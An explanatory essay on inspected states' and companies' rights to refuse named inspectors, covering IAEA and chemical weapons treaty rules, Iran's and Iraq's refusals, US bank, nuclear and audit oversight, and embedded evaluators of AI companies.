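# The right of inspected states and companies to refuse individual inspectors and auditors

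## What it means to refuse a named inspector or auditor

Some states and companies that accept outside inspection keep the right to refuse particular inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, announced this in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023). In November 2026, the nonprofit research lab Transluce disclosed in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the AI company OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends to evaluate OpenAI's work.

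Iran and OpenAI each objected to particular people while still accepting inspection. Iran remained under its agreement with the IAEA, and OpenAI had agreed to let Transluce in. A refusal of this kind is a *named objection*, aimed at a particular person rather than at the inspection or the organisation that sends the person. The state or company under inspection, audit or evaluation is the *overseen party*, and anyone who inspects, audits, examines or evaluates it from outside is an *overseer*. The same terms can serve for nuclear plants and AI companies because in both cases the overseen party has to let outsiders in and would like to know who they are.

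### Who inspects whom

States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. IAEA inspectors then check that nuclear material in those states stays in peaceful use.

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests the company's models or checks its safety claims. Until recently, that often meant testing a finished model shortly before its release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by the evaluator Apollo Research. An *embedded evaluator* instead works inside the company, with access to its internal systems and staff. For example, six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four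 months under an agreement announced in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

The choice of individual matters more when outsiders work inside the company. A developer that seats six of them among its researchers, close to unreleased models and training data, has much more reason to ask who they are than one that gives an outside organisation a login to a finished model.

### The forms a refusal can take

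*Designation* is the formal step that assigns an inspector to a particular state. A state withdraws a designation when it stops accepting that inspector.

Under *prior approval*, an overseer cannot start until the overseen party agrees. In an early IAEA text of the rule, the Agency's Director General proposes an inspector, the state has 30 days to reply, and the Director General may designate the inspector if the state accepts. Under that wording, a state that never replies misses its deadline but still keeps the inspector out, even though it has not refused them.

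Under *acceptance by silence*, a state or company that does not object to an inspector in time is treated as having accepted them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has such a rule. The Technical Secretariat, which carries out inspections under the treaty, sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities, ranks and qualifications. The state must acknowledge the list immediately, and everyone on it counts as designated unless the state rejects them in writing within 30 days.

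An *objection without reasons* takes effect without any explanation from the overseen party. A state that rejects an inspector under the Chemical Weapons Convention "may include the reason" but doesn't have to. Nobody can rebut an unexplained objection, so the only remaining safeguard is against overuse. If refusals leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the Secretariat's work, its Director-General must refer the problem to the treaty's Executive Council. Similarly, the IAEA text lets the Director General take a state's repeated refusals to the Agency's Board.

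An *objection for cause* succeeds only if the overseen party shows a listed ground, such as a conflict of interest, so the wording of the list matters a great deal. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the wording of AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations. One question in its checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. AEF-1 is about disclosure rather than refusal, but an objection clause with the same wording would also miss past and prospective employment.

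Better wording would not fix everything, because much depends on who has the right to object. An overseen party can be expected to object for cause to known critics and to people with ties to its rivals. It is much less likely to object to people biased in its favor. For example, a job offer from a company would tend to make an evaluator too lenient toward that company, which would then have little reason to complain. To keep such evaluators out, someone else needs the power to object to them.

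*Removal after work has begun* gives the overseen party the most information to act on. Before an inspector arrives, a state has only a name and a curriculum vitae. A year later it knows what the inspector asks for, notices and reports. The IAEA text and the Chemical Weapons Convention both allow a state to object at any time after designation, but the Convention sets two limits. An objection takes effect only 30 days after the Secretariat receives it, and a state that has received notice of an inspection may not try to remove anyone from that inspection's team. Since the notice contains the inspectors' names, the state learns who is coming when it is too late to remove them from that inspection.

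Actual rules combine these forms. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state accepts an inspector by staying silent, can object without giving reasons, and can later have an accepted inspector removed. A company could instead have the right to approve auditors in advance but refuse them only on listed grounds.

### Other ways of keeping an overseer out

Refusing an inspection is usually more serious than refusing a named inspector. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject an individual inspector and still be in full compliance. But when an inspection team arrives, the state must let it enter at once and help it reach the site within 12 hours.

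*Selective admission* means that the overseen party chooses which organisations or people may evaluate it at all. OpenAI picked Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its first round of embedded evaluation, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls them all "credible partners". An organisation that a developer never invites has no refusal to cite or appeal, whereas an overseen party that objects to a named person must at least tell somebody that it does not want that person.

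A *need-to-know limit* is a rule that an admitted overseer sees only what someone has judged necessary for the task. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not cleared in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Chemical weapons inspectors face a milder limit. The inspected state may object to a question as irrelevant, but the inspectors may note in their report that the state refused to let someone answer.

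A company's powers to veto individual evaluators, choose the organisation that sends them and limit what they see can substitute for one another. A company that has given up its veto can still choose a more lenient organisation, or admit a strict evaluator and show that person very little. It would therefore be a mistake to judge an objection clause without looking at the other two powers.

### Why overseen parties want the right

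The oldest reason for states to refuse an inspector is sovereignty. A treaty inspector is a foreign official, and the host state gives up many of its ordinary powers over them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have the same personal inviolability as diplomats, and their papers and living quarters have similar protection. Because the host government cannot arrest inspectors, it has some reason to want a say in who they are.

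States and companies also raise similar concerns about secrets, which AI developers describe in terms of security. Safeguards agreements oblige the IAEA to protect industrial secrets, but inspectors still know what they have learned after they leave. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls for outside assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose". Transluce's terms with OpenAI allow OpenAI to screen Transluce's staff for security and confidentiality, among other matters.

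A careless visitor to a reactor or chemical plant could injure people. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this risk mainly through rules of conduct, which require inspectors to follow the site's safety regulations and forbid them to operate the facility. Where such rules apply, safety seems a weak reason to refuse someone who has never broken them.

Fairness is another concern, because an overseen party may believe that a particular overseer is biased or is working for an opponent. In 2010 Iran rejected two IAEA inspectors who had recently worked there, saying that their reporting was incorrect, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010). In 2023 Iran's foreign ministry justified excluding inspectors by citing "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA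 blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). That complaint is about four governments and would not count as cause against any individual inspector.

An overseen party can have an arguable ground for objecting to an assessor and decide not to use it. For an AI company, the obvious worry is that the assessor has ties to a competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, the year before Goodfire agreed to assess Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and OpenAI accepted Goodfire as an assessor despite the investment.

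### Why the right worries others

The right to refuse individual inspectors or auditors raises the fear that the overseen party will shape its own inspection. When Iran barred several inspectors in 2023, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, conceded that the step was "formally permitted". He objected to how Iran had used the right, because it directly and severely damaged the Agency's ability to inspect.

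The 2010 case shows how hard such a dispute is to settle. According to the IAEA's *Inspectors in Iran* (2010), the Agency issued its report on Iran on 31 May and received Iran's objection to two inspectors on 10 June. The Agency declared full confidence in both inspectors and called the report "fully accurate". Iran may have found real errors, or it may have been punishing two people for accurate work. The procedure did not require anyone to find out which, because Iran could object without proving its complaint.

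Evaluators of AI systems also fear punishment for unwelcome findings. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for protection against retaliation when evaluators reach conclusions "unflattering" to the company. The letter asks for secure funding and limits on retaliatory lawsuits. None of its five conditions deals with a company's veto over individual staff, although the signatories say their list is incomplete. A company could use a veto to retaliate quietly, since the evaluating organisation would keep its contract and funding and only the person who found the problem would have to leave.

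An overseer's *strictness* is how likely they are to find and report a real problem, as distinct from reporting false ones. *Filtering* means refusals or access limits that remove the stricter overseers, whatever the motive. As an invented example, suppose an agency has ten inspectors. Five would catch a certain violation eight times in ten and the other five would catch it four times in ten, so an inspector picked at random catches it six times in ten. If the state identifies the strict five and refuses them all, the rate drops to four in ten. If the agency then adds five new inspectors with the same mix as the original group, the rate rises to five in ten, until the state learns enough about the newcomers to refuse the strict ones too.

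The state in this example could produce this result without intending it. It might object only to inspectors whom its plant managers find disruptive, but if those inspectors tend to be the strict ones, the effect is the same. Filtering does much harm only if overseers differ a good deal in strictness and the overseen party can tell which ones are strict. Otherwise, a few refusals do little harm beyond delay and lost experience.

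Defenders of the right can also reply that some inspections would not happen without it. This is most plausible where oversight is voluntary. Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit evaluators. A company that is free to cancel an inspection arrangement may be more willing to accept it if the company can refuse a particular person. The reply is weaker where a treaty or statute already compels inspection, because the inspected party has less to bargain with.

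### Questions for anyone drafting or judging such a right

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, so people writing these agreements have few examples to follow from their own field. The questions below follow the order of events, and each answer limits the possible answers to later questions.

1. Who names the overseer? The IAEA's Director General proposes inspectors to the state. If the overseen party itself picks the person, it hardly needs a right to object.
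2. Who may refuse, and until when? More than one party can hold the right. Where one state's chemical facility stands on another state's territory, the designation procedure applies to both. The cut-off matters as much, because a right that lasts until the final report is also a right to respond to the draft.
3. On what grounds? The answer may be none, or a closed list. A list needs definitions and time limits, as the trouble with "simultaneously" in AEF-1 suggests.
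4. Who decides whether the ground holds? With an objection without reasons, the overseen party has decided by objecting. With an objection for cause, someone else should be judging the evidence, or the list of grounds is only advice.
5. Who supplies the replacement, and how fast? The IAEA's Director General must propose an alternative. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention the number of accepted inspectors must be large enough for availability and rotation. Without some such duty, every refusal shrinks the team.
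6. What does the person then see? Chemical weapons inspectors choose for themselves which items to inspect at a site. OpenAI's embedded evaluators receive access "based on what each evaluation needs", and an agreement that uses such words has to state who determines the need.

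## How states refuse inspectors under arms control treaties

A state can refuse a nuclear inspector through a short procedure in INFCIRC/153, the model text for the IAEA's safeguards agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. Individual agreements copy the model closely, so Iran has much the same right to refuse an inspector as Japan or Canada. The rules for chemical weapons inspectors are stricter in several respects. Iraq had no right to refuse inspectors in the 1990s but tried to do so anyway.

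### Refusing a nuclear inspector

INFCIRC/153 requires the state's prior approval of each inspector and gives the state 30 days to reply. Under paragraph 85, the Director General's letter gives the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each official he proposes. Because the letter includes nationality, a state can refuse every nominee from a particular country.

A state that has accepted an inspector can still object later under paragraph 9. The Director General cannot suspend the objection while he looks into it. When a state asks him to withdraw a designation, he must confirm the withdrawal immediately.

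A state could use this right even against a team that is about to travel. Before a routine inspection, the Agency sends the inspectors' names at least 24 hours ahead for facilities that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and at least a week ahead for most others. INFCIRC/153 doesn't prohibit the state from objecting between receiving the names and the inspection. The Agency may also carry out some routine inspections without notice, so the state doesn't know beforehand which of its accepted inspectors is coming.

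The rule of consent has one exception. When a new agreement enters into force, the Agency needs inspectors quickly to check the state's first inventory of nuclear material. If the two sides cannot complete the designations within 30 days, the Agency can send temporarily designated inspectors.

A state can also keep an inspector out by delaying the visa rather than objecting. INFCIRC/153 requires the state to grant visas "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline.

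The Director General can refer a state that overuses its right of refusal to the Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the Agency's work. The Board considers repeated refusals that would impede inspections "with a view to appropriate action". INFCIRC/153 doesn't define "repeated", "impede" or "appropriate action". The Director General has to show both a pattern of refusals and an effect on inspections, and the state can dispute either.

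The Board's stronger powers are in other paragraphs, and they concern much bigger problems than staffing:

- Under paragraph 18, the Board can decide that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification and call on the state to take it without delay, even if the two sides are still arguing about the agreement.
- Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, it can use the penalties in the Agency's Statute. It can report the state to the UN Security Council, cut off technical assistance or suspend the state's rights as a member.

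In principle, either side can also take most disputes about the agreement to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. A tribunal could perhaps rule that repeated refusals impede inspections. It probably would not order a state to take back a particular inspector, because paragraph 9 makes the state's consent a condition of designation.

### Treating silence as acceptance

Under the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540), a state accepts an inspector unless it objects, and no longer has to give approval in advance. The protocol is a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the protocol's origins to a review of the safeguards system that began after events in Iraq in 1991.

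Under Article 11 of the protocol, the Director General notifies the state once the Board has approved an official as an inspector. The inspector counts as designated unless the state rejects them within three months. To prevent arguments about when the three months began, the notice counts as received seven days after the Agency sends it by registered mail. The protocol also tightens the rule on visas, with states agreeing to issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year (NTI, 2021).

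Article 11 prevents states from blocking inspectors by never replying, but it does not stop a hostile state from refusing them. A government can still refuse an inspector in writing, without giving reasons, and has three months to do so instead of 30 days. It can also still have an inspector withdrawn later.

Most states now work under the additional protocol's newer rule. At the end of 2018, 129 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, and 45 had only the agreement, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021. Its large refusals of inspectors in 2007 and 2023 fell outside those periods, but the protocol would not have prevented them, because Iran objected openly.

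### The chemical weapons rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies on acceptance by silence, but it restricts later objections more than the nuclear texts do.

| | INFCIRC/153 | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a proposal | 30 days | Three months | 30 days after acknowledging the list |
| If the state stays silent | The inspector stays out | The inspector counts as designated | The inspector counts as designated |
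| Objection to a designated inspector | Any time, no waiting period | Any time, no waiting period | Any time, but effective only after 30 days |
| Objection after notice of an inspection | No rule against it | No rule against it | Not allowed for that inspection |
| Visas | "As quickly as possible" | Within a month of a request, valid for at least one year | Within 30 days of acknowledging the list, valid for at least two years |
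| Referral | Board of Governors | Board of Governors | Executive Council |

The waiting period and the ban on late objections together prevent a state from tailoring its objections to a particular visit, though it can still remove inspectors from the list well in advance. For example, if a state expects an inspection in March and objects to an inspector on the first of the month, the Secretariat can still send that inspector until the 31st. If the Secretariat announces the inspection before then and names that inspector as part of the team, the state must accept the inspector.

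The chemical weapons rules also make it easier to refer a state's refusals to the Executive Council. The Director-General can do so if he believes they hamper the Secretariat's work, without showing that they were repeated, so the state has little basis for contesting the referral. The Council can then ask the state to put things right, and it can take serious cases to the full membership or to the United Nations. It cannot appoint an inspector over the state's objection, which the nuclear rules don't allow either.

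### Iraq in 1997

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq accepted this as a condition of the ceasefire. The arrangement gave Iraq no procedure for approving inspectors, and the Council had demanded unconditional access.

On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with Americans on UNSCOM's teams and gave those in the country a week to leave. Iraq accused them of spying, and later disclosures about intelligence agencies' use of the inspections made that charge harder to dismiss. On 12 November the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1137, which condemned the decision, demanded that Iraq reverse it at once and barred the responsible Iraqi officials from foreign travel. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day. Richard Butler,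 UNSCOM's head, then withdrew most of the remaining inspectors rather than continue without the Americans.

The American inspectors returned within about ten days, after Russia brokered a deal and while the United States was building up forces in the Gulf. But in January 1998 Iraq stopped the work of a team led by the American inspector Scott Ritter, complaining that it had too many American and British members.

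Iraq's exclusion of American inspectors was a violation as soon as Iraq announced it, because no agreement permitted it. The Security Council therefore did not have to establish that losing the Americans had damaged inspections. UNSCOM could also stop work for a while, since sanctions on Iraq would stay in place until the inspectors were satisfied. By contrast, if an IAEA Director General withdrew every inspector from a country over one refusal, that country would escape safeguards inspections while they were gone.

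### Iran's refusals from 2006 to 2010

Iran's refusals are a better test of the procedure because they have been legal. In 2006, according to press reports at the time, the IAEA stopped sending Chris Charlier, the Belgian head of its Iran inspection team, into the country at Iran's request. In January 2007, a few weeks after the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran refused 38 more inspectors. The Agency asked Iran to reconsider but said publicly that it still had enough inspectors to do its work, which would have made it difficult to refer Iran to the Board for impeding inspections.

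In June 2010 Iran objected to only the two inspectors whose reporting it disputed, and the Agency took this more seriously. That September it told its Board that Iran's repeated objections to inspectors with experience of its nuclear facilities were hampering inspections. The Agency had evidently stopped judging refusals by how many inspectors remained. An inspector who knows a plant's layout and the past explanations given about it is hard to replace with one who has only read the file, so losing two such inspectors may matter more than losing 38 others.

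### The withdrawals of 2023

At the Board's meeting of 11 to 15 September 2023, Denmark spoke for 63 states, according to the German Foreign Office's *Gemeinsame Erklärung und E3/US-Erklärung zu „NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran“* (2023). The text, which the UK government also published, criticised Iran for removing experienced inspectors and denying visas to Agency officials. Iran had by then withdrawn at least one inspector's designation. It withdrew several more on 16 September, the day after the meeting ended.

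Iran barred eight nuclear inspectors, all from France and Germany, according to Iranian media and a Western diplomat cited in *US, France, UK, Germany urge Iran to reverse bar on nuclear inspectors* (2023), an AFP news agency report published by SpaceWar. A diplomat in Vienna told Dawn that these were the only French and German inspectors on the team and that it already had no Americans or Britons.

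Grossi said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, people with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". Enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. If eight people made up about a third of the core group, it had about two dozen members. The full roster was much larger: 122 inspectors were still designated for Iran in September 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Eight is less than 7 percent of a roster that size, so Iran and the Agency could each cite a figure that supported its own view of how serious the withdrawals were.

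In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to increase the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150 and generally to accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. This did not cover Americans, because Iran had no diplomatic relations with the United States. The deal still placed an unusual limit on Iran's right to refuse inspectors, because it set a minimum number and made it harder to exclude whole nationalities. That limit lapsed in practice when Iran stopped carrying out the deal in February 2021.

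#### Iran's reasons

Iranian officials gave more than one explanation for the 2023 withdrawals:

- The foreign ministry's complaint about four Western governments came on the day itself and concerned their use of the Board, as TASS reported. The Iranian news agency Tasnim also presented the step as an answer to pressure at the Board, in Tasnim's *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*.
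- On 4 October Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, was quoted as saying that the inspectors came from three European countries with a record of "harsh political behaviors" and that Iran had removed those countries' inspectors from the list. The quotation appears in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023).
- Eslami also said that month that the inspectors themselves had "politically oriented agendas", according to Davenport (2023), in *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

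Only the last of these is a complaint about the inspectors themselves, and neither Davenport nor the Agency's report mentions any evidence that Eslami offered for it. The others amount to penalizing inspectors for their nationality. Eslami also referred to three countries, while the press reports mention two. He may have been counting Britain, whose inspectors were already gone, but the public accounts don't make this clear.

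Grossi called the link between governments' statements and inspectors' nationality "extreme and unjustified". In his view, it made the Agency's technical work depend on what member states said about Iran. France, Germany, Britain and the United States demanded that Iran reverse the decision immediately.

Grossi also called the withdrawals "unprecedented". The number of people refused was not unprecedented, since Iran had refused 38 in 2007, also after a hostile decision by other states. The word is more accurate if he meant the loss of so many enrichment specialists at once.

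#### How much damage the withdrawals did

The Agency said the withdrawals affected its work, particularly at the enrichment plants, but it has not published a comparison of inspections before and after them. Outsiders therefore have to judge the effect from what the Agency managed to do later. In December 2024 Iran sharply increased production of highly enriched uranium at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. The Agency asked for more frequent and more intensive inspections there, and Iran agreed. The Agency carried them out without the people Iran had removed, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025).

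The withdrawals did not stop inspections, even at the most sensitive site, but may have made them worse. A less experienced inspector can count cylinders and check seals correctly but miss an unusual piece of piping, and the number of visits would not show the mistake.

### What has happened since

Grossi wrote to Eslami on 31 October 2023, acknowledging Iran's right to object but asking it to let the inspectors return. He warned that their removal risked impeding inspections. Eslami replied that this "assertion" was not compelling and had no legal basis, but said he was exploring ways to meet the request. In June 2024 he told Grossi that Iran's position was unchanged.

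The Agency came closest to resolving the dispute in November 2024, when Grossi visited Tehran. Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, which Grossi welcomed in a statement to the Board (IAEA, 2024). A week after the visit, the Board passed another critical resolution. The Agency formally proposed the four inspectors on 12 December, and Iran rejected them on 16 December. In its letter, Iran referred to developments around the Board's meeting that it said had compromised the two sides' joint efforts, and made no complaint about the inspectors themselves.

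Iran next objected to two inspectors over something they had actually done. After inspecting Fordow on 14 May 2025, they took some pages of a design document to Vienna instead of leaving them in the Agency's office at the plant. The Agency returned the pages on 26 May and expressed regret. In August Iran called the incident a breach of the safeguards agreement and objected to both inspectors. The Agency accepted that the inspectors had made a mistake but called their removal unjustified. It said the pages described parts of the interior without compromising the plant's security, and that confidentiality had not been breached. This account comes from the IAEA's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

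This is the only recent case in which Iran had something close to cause. INFCIRC/153 does not require cause, so nobody had to decide whether mishandling a few pages justified losing two experienced inspectors or only a reprimand. The timing is also somewhat suspicious, because Iran objected eleven weeks after the Agency reported the mistake, on the same date as its letter proposing new terms for inspections in general.

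By then the dispute over individual inspectors had become a small part of a much larger one. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the attacks. The Agency withdrew all its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Between the start of the attacks and the Agency's September report, the only safeguarded facility in Iran that it could access was the Bushehr power plant. In November 2025 the Board urged Iran to apply safeguards fully, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how to resume inspections at the attacked sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

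During 2026 Iran refused inspections as such, on changing conditions:

- In June it denied inspectors access to sites hit in the conflict with Israel and the United States, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026).
- In August Eslami said that the Agency could not inspect damaged facilities until there was an approved protocol for inspections in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so it is a fair guide to what Iran's officials want to be heard saying.
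- In September Iran rejected a return to routine inspections as "materially impracticable" under continuing attack, according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).
- On 29 November Eslami said that Iran would allow no inspections of its nuclear facilities while the Agency refused to condemn the attacks on them, according to Sputnik's *Iran Refuses IAEA Inspections Until Attacks on Nuclear Facilities Are Condemned* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet.

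None of these conditions concerns who the inspectors are. A longer list of acceptable names would not get anyone into Fordow.

### Refusals by other states

Iran is the best-documented case, but other states appear to refuse some inspectors too. Dawn's report on the 2023 withdrawals says that member states can generally veto inspectors and that the Agency considered Iran's step to go beyond normal practice, which implies that refusing some inspectors is normal.

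It is unclear how often states refuse inspectors, because there seems to be no public count of refusals by state. The Agency's safeguards report for 2018, a year in which it made 2,195 inspections, gives some indirect evidence. Its summary of difficulties mentions weak national accounting systems, restricted access to places and records in "a number of States", and trouble getting equipment through customs, but not refused inspectors. Perhaps few states refused anybody that year, or perhaps many did and the Agency found replacements so easily that nobody thought the refusals worth reporting. The summary is consistent with both explanations, though the difference between them matters to anyone judging a new right to object to inspectors.

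From 2021, Syria refused a visa to the leading technical expert on the team examining its declaration of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, would not send the team without the expert, so for well over a year the team could not hold its next full round of consultations in Damascus. The Convention sets a deadline for issuing visas, but Syria ignored it.

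North Korea has refused inspection altogether, and the IAEA has carried out no verification there since April 2009. A government in open conflict with the inspecting body may not bother to object to individual inspectors, so such objections are probably most useful to states that want to stay in the agreement but make inspections less intrusive or register a protest.

### Did referral bring anyone back?

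The Agency's February 2025 report records that Iran had not reversed the 2023 withdrawals, despite requests from Grossi and a call from the Board. Iran has since removed two more people.

Part of the explanation is that the Board was slow and mild. Grossi's letter of October 2023 used the language of the referral clause, but he asked Iran to reconsider and did not announce a referral. The Board took no action against Iran at its November meeting, as Davenport noted. It did not call on Iran to reverse the withdrawals until June 2024, nearly nine months after they happened. It kept the phrase "essential and urgent", which invokes its power under paragraph 18, for traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, but it was acting on a report about undeclared nuclear material and poor cooperation, and the refusal of inspectors was not the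 main charge.

A faster and harsher response from the Board might not have worked better. Everyone agreed that Iran had the right to refuse inspectors, so the Board could complain about the effect of the refusals but could not declare any one of them invalid. Iran also had a respectable argument that the refusals did not impede inspections, which were continuing with more than a hundred other inspectors still on the list. The referral clause works best when a state refuses so many people that inspections visibly stop. If a state removes only a few of the best inspectors, the Agency has to prove that the remaining ones will miss something.

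Pressure from the Board may also have made Iran less willing to accept inspectors. The 2023 withdrawals came a day after a Board meeting, and Iran tied its rejection of the four additional inspectors to the resolution of November 2024. But Iran had only promised to consider those four, and the Board's restraint in the months after November 2023 had not brought any inspectors back. It is therefore far from certain that Iran would have accepted the four if the Board had applied less pressure.

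Excluded inspectors returned to Iraq in 1997, but the Security Council could call their exclusion illegal and had the threat of force behind it. Few organisations that send inspectors will have such backing. A more modest remedy would be to let a designated inspector keep working until the body that hears the referral has decided. Neither INFCIRC/153 nor the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for this, so an inspector can be removed before the Board or the Executive Council has met.

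## Where companies can refuse a named examiner, auditor or monitor

Companies generally have less power over who inspects them than states do under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Iran, for example, can reject an IAEA inspector without giving a reason, but a US bank cannot reject a government examiner. Companies have more say when the overseer comes from a private firm, and the most when they hire the overseer themselves.

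### Bank examiners

Federal agencies examine US banks whether or not the banks agree. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, examines national banks and keeps teams of examiners permanently at the largest ones. The agency picks the examiners, and federal banking law gives the bank no right to refuse any of them. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years.

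A bank can appeal against an examiner's conclusions, but an appeal does not let it choose who does the next examination. Since 1994 federal law has required each banking agency to hear appeals on important matters, such as a bank's rating or the classification of a large loan. Each agency must also have an ombudsman and safeguards to stop examiners from retaliating against banks that appeal. A bank that considers its examiner hostile can only complain to the examiner's superiors, who are free to leave the examiner in place.

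The law also guards against examiners who may be too friendly to the banks they examine. A senior examiner who leaves the agency usually must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently examined. Examiners generally cannot borrow from a bank they examine, except through ordinary credit cards and home mortgages.

A strict examiner's job may be at risk even when the bank has no veto. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. Segarra alleged in a lawsuit that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy, and the New York Fed denied firing her over the finding. A court dismissed the suit on a legal point without deciding who was right. There is no public evidence that Goldman asked for her removal. An agreement that only limits the overseen party's veto does not protect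 overseers from their own employers.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chooses inspectors and stations them full-time at nuclear power plants. The plant's operator must give them office space and, under the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw, "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors must still identify themselves and follow the plant's ordinary rules on security, radiation and safety.

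Operators tested this rule soon after it took effect in August 1979. Upright's *Inspector Access to Facilities* (1979) reports that an inspector had to wait an hour and a half to enter one plant, and that the NRC's regional staff planned to cite the operator. Wisconsin Electric, which ran the Point Beach plant, proposed to escort every inspector unless the company decided that the inspector and the plant's staff knew each other well enough. It argued that escorts were needed for safety and that the NRC would not cover damage an inspector caused.

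Wisconsin Electric's plan would have given the company some control over individual inspectors, because it could have let familiar ones walk around freely and kept others under watch. According to the NRC's *Inspector Access to Facilities*, the agency's lawyers rejected most of the plan. The company could require an escort for an inspector who was still learning the site, if it did the same for new employees. It could also require escorts for non-resident inspectors in radiation, contaminated and other sensitive areas. Otherwise, delaying an inspector at the gate longer than a regular employee was a violation.

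An operator with a grievance against an inspector can complain. Under Management Directive 8.17, which the NRC adopted in 2004, a complaint can concern misconduct, such as dishonesty or a conflict of interest, or poor performance, such as technical incompetence. It goes through these steps:

1. The operator takes the complaint to a senior NRC manager or directly to the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates misconduct. If the operator tells another NRC employee instead, that employee passes it on but may not investigate.
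2. The senior manager sends allegations of misconduct to the Inspector General, who can investigate them or send them back. The inspector's own managers usually handle complaints about performance.
3. If managers investigate, the inspector should, where practicable, get a chance to respond before they discuss the matter with other people at the plant.
4. The senior manager recommends what to do, and a regional administrator or office director must approve it.

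Under the directive, managers should consider taking an inspector off an assignment only when necessary to protect the inspector, avoid compromising an investigation or protect the NRC's legitimate interests. They should also consider waiting until the inspector has issued a report before telling the inspector about the complaint, so that nobody can suspect that the complaint influenced the report.

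An NRC inspector normally keeps working while the NRC looks into a complaint, whereas an IAEA inspector has to stop as soon as a state objects. The drawback for the operator is that the NRC is judging its own employee, although the Inspector General offers some independence.

The NRC's commissioners also told staff in 1991 to gather general feedback from operators and report on it every year, according to the agency's *Change Notice 25-004* (2025). If several plants describe the same inspector as unreasonable, managers can look into it, though none of those plants can veto the inspector.

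### The dispute between the US audit regulator and China

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The firms have no right to choose their inspectors, but a foreign firm's government can obstruct an inspection.

Most governments reached arrangements with US regulators after 2002, but China did not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). In 2009 China's securities regulator issued rules that restricted US regulators' work there. Chinese companies kept raising money in New York, while the PCAOB could not properly check the firms that audited them.

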